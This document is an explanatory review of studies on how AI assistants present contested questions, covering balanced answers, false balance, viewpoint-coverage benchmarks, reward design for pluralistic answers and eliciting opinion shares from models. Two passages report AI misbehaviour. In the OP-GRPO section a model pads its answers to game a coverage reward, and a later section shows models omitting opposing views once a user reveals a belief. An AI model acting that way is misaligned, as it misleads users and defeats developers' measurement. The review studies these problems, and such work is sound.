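GPT wrote both the balanced answers and its own ordinary ones, so comparing the two gives the clearest view of the format's effect. The balanced format raised approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lowered it by 0.03 on the liberal side. A small gap in approval between the sides isn't enough, however. Grok's ordinary answers were nearly as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, and they reached the frontier on only one of 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced answers.

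On average, each side rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than the answer arguing its own case, a drop of roughly 8%. The drop was 2% or less when the statement was "This AI response is fair" instead of "I approve of this AI response". Each side rated the answer arguing the opposing case just under 0.5, close to indifference.

The balanced answer did worse on some issues than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval of it was 26% lower than their approval of their own side's case, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who object to including the other side at all. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may understandably feel that even a closing sentence about trade-offs concedes too much. All the responses tended to score lower when the question was worded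 in charged rather than neutral terms.

Stray and colleagues define the rule for a single answer to a single question, but the 29,736 readings were spread over 1,600 responses, so each response had only about 19 readers, or nine or ten a side. The results therefore compare types of response across an issue. They support the four-paragraph format but don't show which answer to a particular question is best. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who has typed a question in anger may have less patience with the other side.

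### What readers disliked

Participants also explained in writing what they liked and disliked, and a language model sorted the comments. Balanced answers were the least disliked. Only 4% of their readings scored 0.25 or lower across all the statements, compared with 7% for ordinary answers and 14% for one-sided ones. Among the people who gave balanced answers these low scores, 10% complained of false balance, compared with 6% for ordinary answers. One person wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

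Ten per cent of 4% is about one reading in 250, or some 15 comments in the whole study, so this complaint was rare. But Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, where false balance should be rare. We can therefore infer little from this figure about how often readers would object, or should, to answers about vaccines.

Among the low scorers, 20% found the balanced answer unclear or incoherent, twice the share for ordinary answers. Comments from people who liked the answers also suggest that the format leaves less room for evidence and practical next steps. Two-thirds of those who liked a balanced answer praised its balance, but only 3% mentioned evidence and 2% practical next steps, compared with 10% and 6% for ordinary answers. Two positions and a neutral closing take up most of a 150-word answer. The better answer to the cheating question still offers some practical help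 by ending with questions the user can act on.

A deeper problem with using approval as a measure is that people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. A side that complains more readily could therefore pull the equal-approval answer in its direction. Stray and colleagues also respond to the earlier objection that neutrality favours whichever side is already stronger. They argue that people often disagree about which side is stronger, and that openly favouring either would drive the other away. They see neutrality as a way to keep a source that both sides trust. They accept that some cases call for a different weighting, and would exclude some positions altogether, such as incitement to imminent violence.

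Readers may also approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect the rule to push answers towards accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave this hypothesis for future work to test, and it depends on readers recognising misleading arguments.

### Perceived slant

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger lean, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

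One question was whether to abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba said yes, because human life is always valuable, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers saw this as left-leaning. A neutral answer from Google's model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model.

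Hall's later essay, *AI’s Political Architecture*, reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers judged unslanted. This fits the PARETO results, though part of the link may arise because people call an answer unslanted when they think it is good. The ranking of models by slant is less stable. Grok ranked as the most left-leaning model in Hall's run from late summer 2025, but a later version had almost no overall lean in PARETO. The studies used different questions, measures and model versions, so a developer can't rely on an old slant score for a new model.

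A developer also can't rely on an AI judge to rate slant, at least on this evidence, because Hall writes that models' ratings often differ from those of real Americans. Even human ratings can reward the wrong thing. According to Harrison, the neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and the poor answer about the cheating partner is full of such words. A developer who trained a model only to look unslanted might well get more answers like that one, so developers should also ask whether the reader learned any reasons.

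Appearing biased can make an assistant less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received a message portraying the model as politically biased before it challenged their misconceptions. Those who received the stronger version of the message found the model about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in chatbots also fell, but only by 0.1. If people who see an assistant as partisan also discount its corrections, treating disputed values fairly may help people believe it about facts.

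### Balanced, agreeing and opposing chatbots

Winning people's trust is easier than changing their minds. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection. In each round, one chatbot gave an argument for and an argument against whatever the participant had said, one always agreed, and one always disagreed. Afterwards, participants discussed the same topic with a person, who was in fact a researcher following a script.

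| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their stance after the chat | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 5.49 |
| Agreeing | 27 | 33% | 5.17 |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 4.56 |

A change of stance here includes moving from a definite answer to "not sure". The opposing chatbot changed more people's stances than the balanced one did, but this result is fragile because it rests on 16 people against nine and wouldn't be significant after a correction for comparing three groups. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots wasn't significant even without that correction. The evidence that participants trusted the opposing chatbot less is stronger. Some called it pushy or rigid, and one thought it unreliable because it switched to her opinion after she challenged it once.

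The study had no group without a chatbot, so it isn't clear that the balanced chatbot changed anyone's mind. The chatbots also ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, and few people build their identity around the topic. Still, the results suggest that a user who wants to test an opinion needs something other than an even-handed list. If someone writes "I've decided to tell her, what am I missing?", the assistant should give the best case for silence, even though that answer is one-sided, because the user already has reasons to tell her.

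### When balance misleads

Giving each view equal space is appropriate when both sides have a reasonable case. Equal space creates false balance if the evidence has settled the question, and readers may think that experts are divided.

Journalists have long faced this problem. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes complaints that it gave fringe views equal airtime and that stations avoided contentious topics so they wouldn't have to give everyone airtime. Newspapers followed a similar norm voluntarily. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Although scientists were far from evenly divided, just over half the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming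 and the view that natural changes alone explain it.

Language models can make the same mistake. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer. False balance can also occur outside science, since a comparison of harms is partly a moral judgment and can still have an obvious answer.

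A study of a news chatbot suggests that readers may not object when an answer is falsely balanced. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four rejected it or opposed climate action, in some cases by alleging a secret plot. Participants chose at least four of the headlines, read a short summary of each, and rated the chatbot.

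In the main study, 84 people with strong conspiracy beliefs rated their trust in Infobot at an average of 5.48 out of 7, and 93 people with weak ones rated it at 4.39. Because the two groups held similar views on whether humans cause warming, the researchers ran another study that selected people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The averages were similar, at 5.54 and 4.54, though this study had only 58 people. In both studies, both groups' average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale.

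The study can't show that people trusted Infobot because it was balanced, although some accounts treat the result as good news about reaching people who distrust the media. The study had no one-sided chatbot for comparison, and its instructions told participants that chatbots like Infobot present a balanced selection of news. Infobot also offered a menu of headlines and summaries rather than writing its own answers. Above all, the researchers didn't test whether anyone's beliefs about the climate became more accurate. People with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time than other participants reading three of the four mainstream articles, and on one of those they averaged 13 seconds while the others averaged 30.

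In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Dubey warned that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation". This is a serious problem for maximum equal approval. If one group rejects climate science and the other accepts it, an answer that sets the two views side by side might score tolerably with both. A plain statement of the science might score too low with the first group to win. The developer therefore has to decide which facts are settled before asking anyone for approval, and then compare only answers that get those facts right.

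### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is to tell readers how much support each view has. For example, the assistant would say that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of global warming, rather than "some scientists think humans are warming the planet, while others disagree".

Experiments suggest that telling readers where most experts stand helps but doesn't always prevent a false impression of balance. Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, found that people who read opposing arguments about climate change in a balanced format thought scientists agreed less than they do. A statement about the weight of evidence counteracted this, at least in part. Koehler (2016) showed participants how many economists were on each side of various policy questions, and gave some of them a comment from one economist on each side as well. Those who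 read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which economists largely agreed from questions on which they were split, even though they had seen the same counts.

A number in an answer's first sentence may do little good if two equally vivid paragraphs follow it. The space given to each view should also reflect the evidence. If a user asks about the minority view, the assistant can explain it accurately and then, in the same paragraph, give the reason most experts reject it, so that the user doesn't see the claim without the objection.

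Many real questions combine a settled fact with an open choice, and there the assistant has to treat the two parts differently. To "Should we tax carbon to stop climate change?", it might reply:

"Human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and nearly all climate scientists agree. Whether to tax carbon is a different kind of question. Supporters want companies to pay for the damage their pollution does to other people, and expect companies to pollute less as a result. Opponents say the tax raises energy bills, which hurts poorer households most, and that factories may move abroad."

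People who favour the tax and people who oppose it can both judge whether the answer presents their case fairly, and the developer can rewrite the sentences that present each case until they are fair. The answer's first sentence should stay as it is, even if removing it would raise the approval score.

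## Training and scoring coverage of the views raters hold

Coverage is the fraction of people's views on a question that an answer represents. An answer can describe two positions fairly and still have incomplete coverage because it leaves out a third that many raters hold. Stray and colleagues measured approval, which differs from coverage because someone can approve of an answer that never mentions their own position.

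### Asking the people who hold each view

To measure coverage, a developer needs a list of the views people hold. An early benchmark, *DebateQA* (2024), paired debatable questions with written partial answers, each from one perspective, and checked how fully a model's answer covered them. The score therefore depended on how well the partial answers represented the views people hold.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let participants supply the views instead. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has five steps:

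1. Each participant reads a question and writes their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rate from 1 to 5 how far each one represents their perspective.
3. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.
4. An algorithm groups people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. Each group stands for one view.
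5. An answer covers a view if the group's average rating is at least 4, or "mostly represented".

Grouping by votes puts two people together when they accept the same statements, even if they would word their position differently. On average, participants agreed with 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some gap was inevitable because the algorithm formed the groups from those same votes.

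The coverage of an answer to question x is

coverage(x) = (1 / |W(x)|) · Σ c(y), summed over every view y in W(x)

W(x) is the set of views on the question, |W(x)| is the number of views in that set, and c(y) is 1 if the answer covers view y and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

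One question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and participants' views fell into six groups. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered the view that gun laws should be stricter, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%. Its unweighted score was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score was about 0.66. The other seven models' answers covered none of the views.

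The same method would work for the cheating poll, where in the hypothetical breakdown 40 raters would simply tell the friend, 30 would stay out of it and 30 would find out more first. An answer that satisfied only the first two groups would score 0.67 unweighted and 0.70 weighted. However, the cut-off at 4 makes these scores unstable. If ratings within a group of 30 typically lie about one point from the group's average, an answer whose true average is 4.1 will average below 4 in about 29% of panels.

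### What OvertonBench found

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,208 people in the United States, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Fifteen questions were political, and the other 45 concerned religion, family, work and other everyday values, including "What do you think about cheating in relationships?"

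| | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a single view on each question | 0.169 | 0.524 (if it is the largest) |
| Lowest model (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Highest model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Counting a view if any of the eight models covered it | 0.687 | 0.768 |

By this measure, the average answer left out about six views in ten. The ranking of the models is less informative, because on the unweighted score only Gemma differed from the average by more than chance would explain. The ranking also depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest, but on the other questions DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

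Oddly, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524 in the weighted column, which is the score an answer would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. This may be partly because many of the groups are tiny. On a question about firing government workers, the algorithm divided about 60 people into 19 groups. The answer from o4-mini covered four groups containing 71% of the participants. That left about 17 people in the other 15 groups, so most of those groups had only one member.

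A group of one passes whenever that person gives a 4 or a 5, while a large group passes only if its average is high enough. Tiny groups can also inflate the pooled score of 0.687, because someone who rates eight answers has eight chances to give a 4. A developer with 100 raters could avoid much of this by counting a group as a view only if it has at least five people.

The rating question may also lead people to mark down balanced answers. People who want stricter gun laws may give a 5 to an answer that argues for such laws, and a 3 to a balanced answer that gives their case one paragraph out of four. If everyone rates the balanced answer 3, it counts as covering none of their views. That might be why most models scored zero on gun control, and it makes a perfect score of 1.0 a doubtful target when the views contradict one another.

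This may also help to explain why models with higher coverage weren't rated as more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant ratings from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality across the seven models in both studies. o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but was rated the second most slanted in the earlier study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out anything people might object to. That is plausible, but with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be positive.

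### Can a model stand in for the raters?

Collecting thousands of new ratings for every version of an assistant is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a model could predict them. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and the participant's ratings of other models' answers to the same question, and asked it to predict the missing rating. Its predictions for the political questions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate than an estimate based on how generously each person tends to rate.

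The usually quoted result is a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores. To get it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predicted ones, ranked all eight models again, and compared the new ranking with the human one. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the results. Because the other seven models kept their human ratings each time, the correlation would still have averaged about 0.84 if the judge had put the remaining model in a random position.

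Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores alone is a harder test. Using the published scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, largely because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to shortlist models before a human study. The judge's top four included three of the human top four, where a random choice would include two on average. Shortlisting this way might save some money, but the result is weak support for using the judge to choose between two similar versions of an assistant.

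The eight models with human ratings date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer scores come from AI judges. On the political questions, the Gemini judge scored Grok 4 at 0.348, GPT-5.1 at 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. Those three newer models are also from 2025. In June 2026, the project page of Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed only the original eight models, so human ratings offer little guidance on how well current assistants cover people's views.

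### Padding and validity

Adding a view to a list can raise its coverage but can't lower it. A developer who rewards coverage alone will therefore encourage long lists. Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing it with validity, the fraction of the views in an answer that people actually hold:

coverage = (views both stated and held) / (views held)

validity = (views both stated and held) / (views stated)

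A padded answer to the cheating question could give all three positions from the poll and then add seven that no rater holds, such as hiring a detective, posting about it anonymously or telling the friend's parents. The last column of the table gives F1, which is twice the product of the two measures divided by their sum.

| Answer | Views stated | Views stated and held | Coverage | Validity | F1 |
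|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the friend | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All three positions | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three, plus seven that nobody holds | 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The padded answer ties for first when answers are scored on coverage alone, but falls slightly below the plain verdict when the score includes validity. The developer also has to merge paraphrases before counting views, or "tell her" and "be honest with her" will count as two.

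Search engineers call these measures recall and precision. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, use them in PluralEval, which takes its views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. The method splits comments into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and summarises each group as one view. A language model then checks whether an answer contains each view. On 100 pairs of answers and views, the model agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a slightly different point, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

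A view that matches nothing on the list may be one that people hold rather than padding. If 1% of the population holds a position, a panel of 100 random raters has a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. Before counting an unmatched view as invalid, the developer can ask the raters whether any of them would defend it.

Full coverage may be too high a standard if even one group of people wouldn't fully cover the views of another. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* measures how often model-written text stays within the range of human responses and how much of that range it covers. It compares the models' coverage with how well one sample of people covers another. The models fell well short of that human standard, mostly because they missed the less typical responses. A developer could set a similar standard for the cheating question by splitting the 100 raters in half and checking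 how many of the views in one half also appear in the other.

Scores also depend on what counts as a view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares human-written and model-written book reviews. Gemini 2.5, prompted to write as various people, covered 98% of the topics human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the positions reviewers took on those topics. Similarly, an answer that mentions honesty and privacy covers two topics in the cheating debate without telling the user what anyone concludes from them.

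Even counting the views in a text is hard for models. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates and Reddit discussions, found that they tend to overestimate the number. A judge that overcounts the views in an answer will underestimate the answer's validity.

### Combining several models

Ordinary training already brings some variety into a single answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared base models with versions trained to be helpful. The trained models' answers varied less from one run to the next, but each answer was longer and combined information that the base model had spread over several. To measure this for viewpoints, the researchers counted how often answers to yes-or-no questions gave both sides. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that real questions rarely have just two sides, and this method would miss the raters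 who want to find out more before telling the friend.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced a system that adds missing views by using several models. Small models, each trained on texts from a different community, write comments on the question, and a larger model merges the comments into one answer. The system's answers covered up to 50% more of the values on a fixed list than the alternatives tested, and human evaluators more often judged them to be pluralistic.

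A modular system makes it fairly easy to see where a view came from, and the developer can add a community without retraining everything. But it has to run several models for each answer. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that no method of merging the comments can restore a view missing from all of them. If each model gets equal weight, splitting one community's model into two doubles that community's influence, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

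### Rewarding coverage directly

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model to give several views without being asked. Their method, OP-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

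To score an answer, the program matches its views to the reference views for that question. Each answer contains a list of perspectives, followed by a summary for the reader. A small language model turns each listed perspective and each reference view into a vector, and the program measures how similar the vectors are. It masks words that come from the question, because "friend" and "partner" would otherwise make every view on cheating look alike. It then pairs the most similar perspective and reference view, removes both, and repeats until no remaining pair has a similarity of at least 0.70. Two rewordings of "tell her" therefore can't both match the same reference view.

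The total reward is the sum of three terms:

R = R_coverage + R_uniqueness + R_format

- R_coverage depends on the share of reference views matched. It starts at 0.3 for any match, and rises by 0.3 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, to a maximum of 1.5.
- R_uniqueness is 0.3 if all the listed perspectives are distinct, 0.2 if more than 80% are, and 0.1 if more than 60% are.
- R_format is at most 0.2, for following the required layout without repeating lines.

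On questions with five reference views, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 after training with one-to-one matching and 39.4 after training without it. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness term, the score hardly changed, but after about 20 training steps the answers grew longer and longer. They call this reward hacking, because the model was padding its answers to raise coverage without adding distinct views. When they gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the score fell to 43.7.

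The uniqueness term discourages repetition, but not the padding in the table above. Ten distinct views, seven of which nobody holds, earn 1.5 for coverage and 0.3 for uniqueness, the same as the three held views alone. The coverage term also rises in steps, so an answer that matches four of five reference views already gets the maximum. The model gains nothing by adding the fifth, which could be the one that a minority holds. A developer could fix both problems by multiplying coverage by validity and rewarding the result without steps.

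### How much did the training help?

For the main test, Fu and colleagues used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. The score is the average probability, on a scale of 0 to 100, that an answer implies the reference views, not the percentage of views covered.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted to give several perspectives | 27.2 |
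| Qwen2.5-3B, after OP-GRPO training | 46.7 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to give several perspectives | 39.2 |

The trained model, with 3 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.4 in a comparison that favoured it. The reference views in the test came from the same dataset as those in training, and they describe values, rights and duties, such as a right to privacy or a duty to be honest. The prompt for the other models suggested "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", so an answer that followed it could be thorough and still match few of the references. Part of the trained model's gain probably came from learning what sort of view the dataset contains.

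Fu and colleagues also scored the models on other questions, from OvertonBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and the results support this reading. Training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.326 to 0.359, a much smaller gain. An 8-billion-parameter model improved more, from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.441.

These scores aren't comparable with the human ones, because Fu and colleagues changed the judge's instructions. The original judge predicted how far a person would feel that the whole answer represented their view. Fu and colleagues told the judge to assess whether the answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the person's view, and not to mark it down merely for including others. They argue that the original wording favours answers that take one side, the problem described earlier for gun control. The change is reasonable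 for testing answers that give several views, and they describe it openly, but the new standard is easier to meet. Human raters could judge both whether an answer includes their view and whether it represents that view well.

The training also didn't use raters' votes. The reference views come from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a language model wrote considerations for everyday situations and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues found repeated ideas in 16,123 of about 31,000 situations and removed the repeats. Where too few views remained, another model wrote more, and people checked and edited them. Reviewers can confirm that a view makes sense, but their review doesn't show whether anyone holds it, how many people do, or whether the list leaves out a common view.

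When asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model listed ten perspectives, including autonomy, a right to leisure, a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. Hardly anyone would state their position as "a right to privacy". Someone who thinks gaming is fine could accept half the list as reasons for that one view. A similar answer to the cheating question might name honesty, loyalty, privacy and compassion without mentioning the option of talking to the partner first.

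A developer could keep the method and replace the references. For the cheating poll, the three positions would come from the raters' written reasons, and the raters could confirm that each summary states their view. The reward could also weight each position by the number of people who hold it. Each question would need its own panel, which would be expensive for the 12,000 situations that Fu and colleagues used in the reinforcement learning stage. A few hundred well-studied questions might be more realistic. The developer could keep some of them out of training to test whether the model has learned to look for missing views on new questions.

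### When the user has already taken a side

Most coverage tests use neutral questions, but users often reveal what they think. Mundada and colleagues added a user's belief to the prompt and found that models then covered fewer of the views in the Reddit threads, mainly by leaving out opposing ones. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The added belief also affected how models judged public opinion. Given two opinions from a forum about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular one 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief.

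The coverage test combined several answers to each prompt, and a reviewer objected that a user normally reads only one. A single answer can't cover more views than the combined set, so users may see fewer views than the test suggests. The experiment also used only threads with many contradictory opinions, where there is more to leave out, so the drop may be smaller on questions with less conflict.

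On the cheating question, a user who writes "I think it's none of my business, but what do other people think?" is therefore less likely to read the case for telling the friend, even though they asked for other views and already know the case for silence. A developer can test for this by reusing the neutral and leaning prompts from the test of verdicts and scoring all the answers against the same list of views.

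The same idea could work in training. The developer would add a user's opinion to half the prompts and leave the reference views unchanged, so that an answer loses reward if it drops the position the user disagrees with. Those prompts should all ask what people think, since some other requests call for a one-sided answer.

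## Giving probabilities and vote shares

A user who has read both sides of the cheating question may still want to know how many people take each side, or how likely it is that telling the friend is right. Turning 52 votes out of 100 into a probability that the 52 are correct requires several doubtful assumptions.

### How much a majority proves

Votes can be evidence of truth. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out a formula for this in the eighteenth century, and List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives a more general one. Suppose the question has a true answer, each rater has the same chance c of voting for it, whichever answer it is, and the votes are independent of one another given the truth. Let r be the probability of "yes" before anyone votes. If yes wins by m votes, the probability that yes is correct is

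r·c^m / (r·c^m + (1 − r)·(1 − c)^m)

With c at 0.55 and r at 0.5, the majority in a 52 to 48 vote, a margin of 4, is right with probability 0.69. In a 520 to 480 vote, a margin of 40, that probability is above 0.999. The majority's share is 52% in both votes, so the share can't be the probability that the majority is right.

Because only the margin counts, a vote of 4 to 0 is as strong evidence as a vote of 52 to 48. List compares 12 jurors who all vote guilty with 1,000 who divide 507 to 493. If each juror is right 55% of the time and the prior odds are even, the unanimous jury has a 0.92 probability of being right and the divided jury has 0.94, since its margin is 14 rather than 12. Most people would rather trust the unanimous jury, and with real juries they may well be right, because the formula's assumptions rarely hold. The table shows how the 0.69 changes when one assumption changes.

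| Assumption | Probability that the 52 are right |
|---|---|
| Raters are right 55% of the time, and the prior odds are even | 0.69 |
| Raters are right 51% of the time | 0.54 |
| Raters are right 45% of the time | 0.31 |
| "Yes" had a prior probability of only 20% | 0.36 |
| Raters vote yes 60% of the time when yes is right, and 48% of the time when no is right | 0.27 |

In the last row, raters do better than chance whichever answer is true, but they recognise a true yes more easily than a true no. The expected number of yes votes is 60 if the answer is yes and 48 if it is no. A count of 52 is closer to 48, so a narrow yes majority is evidence for no. List shows that the margin alone doesn't determine how strongly a vote supports an answer when raters are better at recognising one answer than the other.

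A large poll can also show that the assumptions are wrong. If 10,000 raters split 5,200 to 4,800, then according to the formula, the majority is almost certainly right. But raters who are right 55% of the time should cast about 5,500 votes for the true answer, and 5,200 is six standard deviations below that. If the share stays at 52%, the raters are right either 52% or 48% of the time, and nobody can tell which from the votes.

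Raters who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this to common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language, or noise and heat that make everyone judge badly. Suppose the usual advice is sound on 80% of questions, where each rater is right 60% of the time, but misleads people on the other 20%, where each rater is right only 35% of the time. Each rater is then right 55% of the time on average. But the majority of a huge panel will be right on the 80% and wrong on the 20%, so hiring more raters can't raise the panel's reliability above 80%.

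One could try to restore independence by considering only questions with the same common causes. But on the misleading questions, raters do worse than chance, and Condorcet's result requires them to do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can almost never justify both independence and competence for the same set of background facts.

A question of values may have no right answer for the votes to be evidence of. According to the encyclopedia, a standard that people construct together would be enough to provide one, as long as it existed before the vote. The ambiguity of "should" is a more practical problem, because a rater's chance of being right is undefined until someone says which sense is meant.

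An assistant can still give probabilities for parts of the question that have answers. The developer could check a claim like "I think there's a 70% chance your friend would want to know" by asking people who have been in the friend's position. "There's a 70% chance that telling is right" expresses how sure the assistant is, but nobody can check the 70% against outcomes.

### Three ways to get a share from a model

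When a poll exists, the assistant should look up the result. But nobody has polled most of the questions users ask, so it often has to estimate how people would answer.

Language models write in small units called tokens, and compute a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt offers A for telling and B for keeping quiet, the developer can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". The developer can also ask the model 100 times to answer the question as a member of the public, and count the answers. The simplest method is to ask the model for the distribution, which gives a reply such as "A: 55%, B: 45%".

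If the model answers with a single letter, repeated sampling at the standard setting reproduces the token probabilities, apart from random variation, but the results can differ when the model writes more. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models gave interview answers in their own words, without seeing the options, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. This prevents a model from favouring an option because of its position in the list, but it adds the sorting model's mistakes.

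In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared the methods on two sets of opinion-survey questions and a survey of which books people would like to read. To test sampling, they asked the model for 30 answers in one reply. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the true ones. On a yes-or-no question, this is the gap between the model's yes share and the true one.

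| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Stated distributions came closest for every model. Raw token probabilities scored worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. They concentrate on one or two options, even when the prompt contains the right answer. For example, when the prompt gave a coin's exact bias, the token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly off, while the model's stated numbers were much closer. The comparison puts sampling at a slight disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would score 0.115.

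The best method was still not very accurate. On a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.229 would mean saying 75% when the true share was 52%. On the two American datasets, GPT-4's stated distributions beat people's guesses about how others would answer, by 0.204 to 0.250. Meister and colleagues consider this a low bar because people are known to misjudge the other party's opinions.

Newer models do somewhat better, but their accuracy varies by country. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the answer distributions that models stated with World Values Survey results in 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.862 out of 1, which corresponds to an error of about 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States but only 0.786 for Egypt. Asking in the language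 of the country's questionnaire improved the match in over 82% of cases.

### What models state and what they answer

A model can state a distribution that resembles public opinion and still assign a higher token probability to an answer with a lower stated share. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict the answers of people from different countries. On 37% of the World Values Survey questions, the option with the highest stated share differed from the option with the highest token probability.

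The two distributions also differ in shape. Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured this with entropy, on a scale from 0, when one option gets everything, to 1, when all options get equal shares. Over three other datasets and six models, the average was 0.75 for people's answers, 0.85 for stated distributions and 0.32 for token probabilities. So the stated distributions were too flat and the token probabilities much too sharp.

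A model can score well by spreading its guesses evenly over the options, even if it knows little about how people answer. The model OLMo matched Mongolians' answers more closely than those from all but one of the other countries and regions, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, as OLMo's guesses were. A developer should therefore always compare a model's score with the score for giving every option an equal share.

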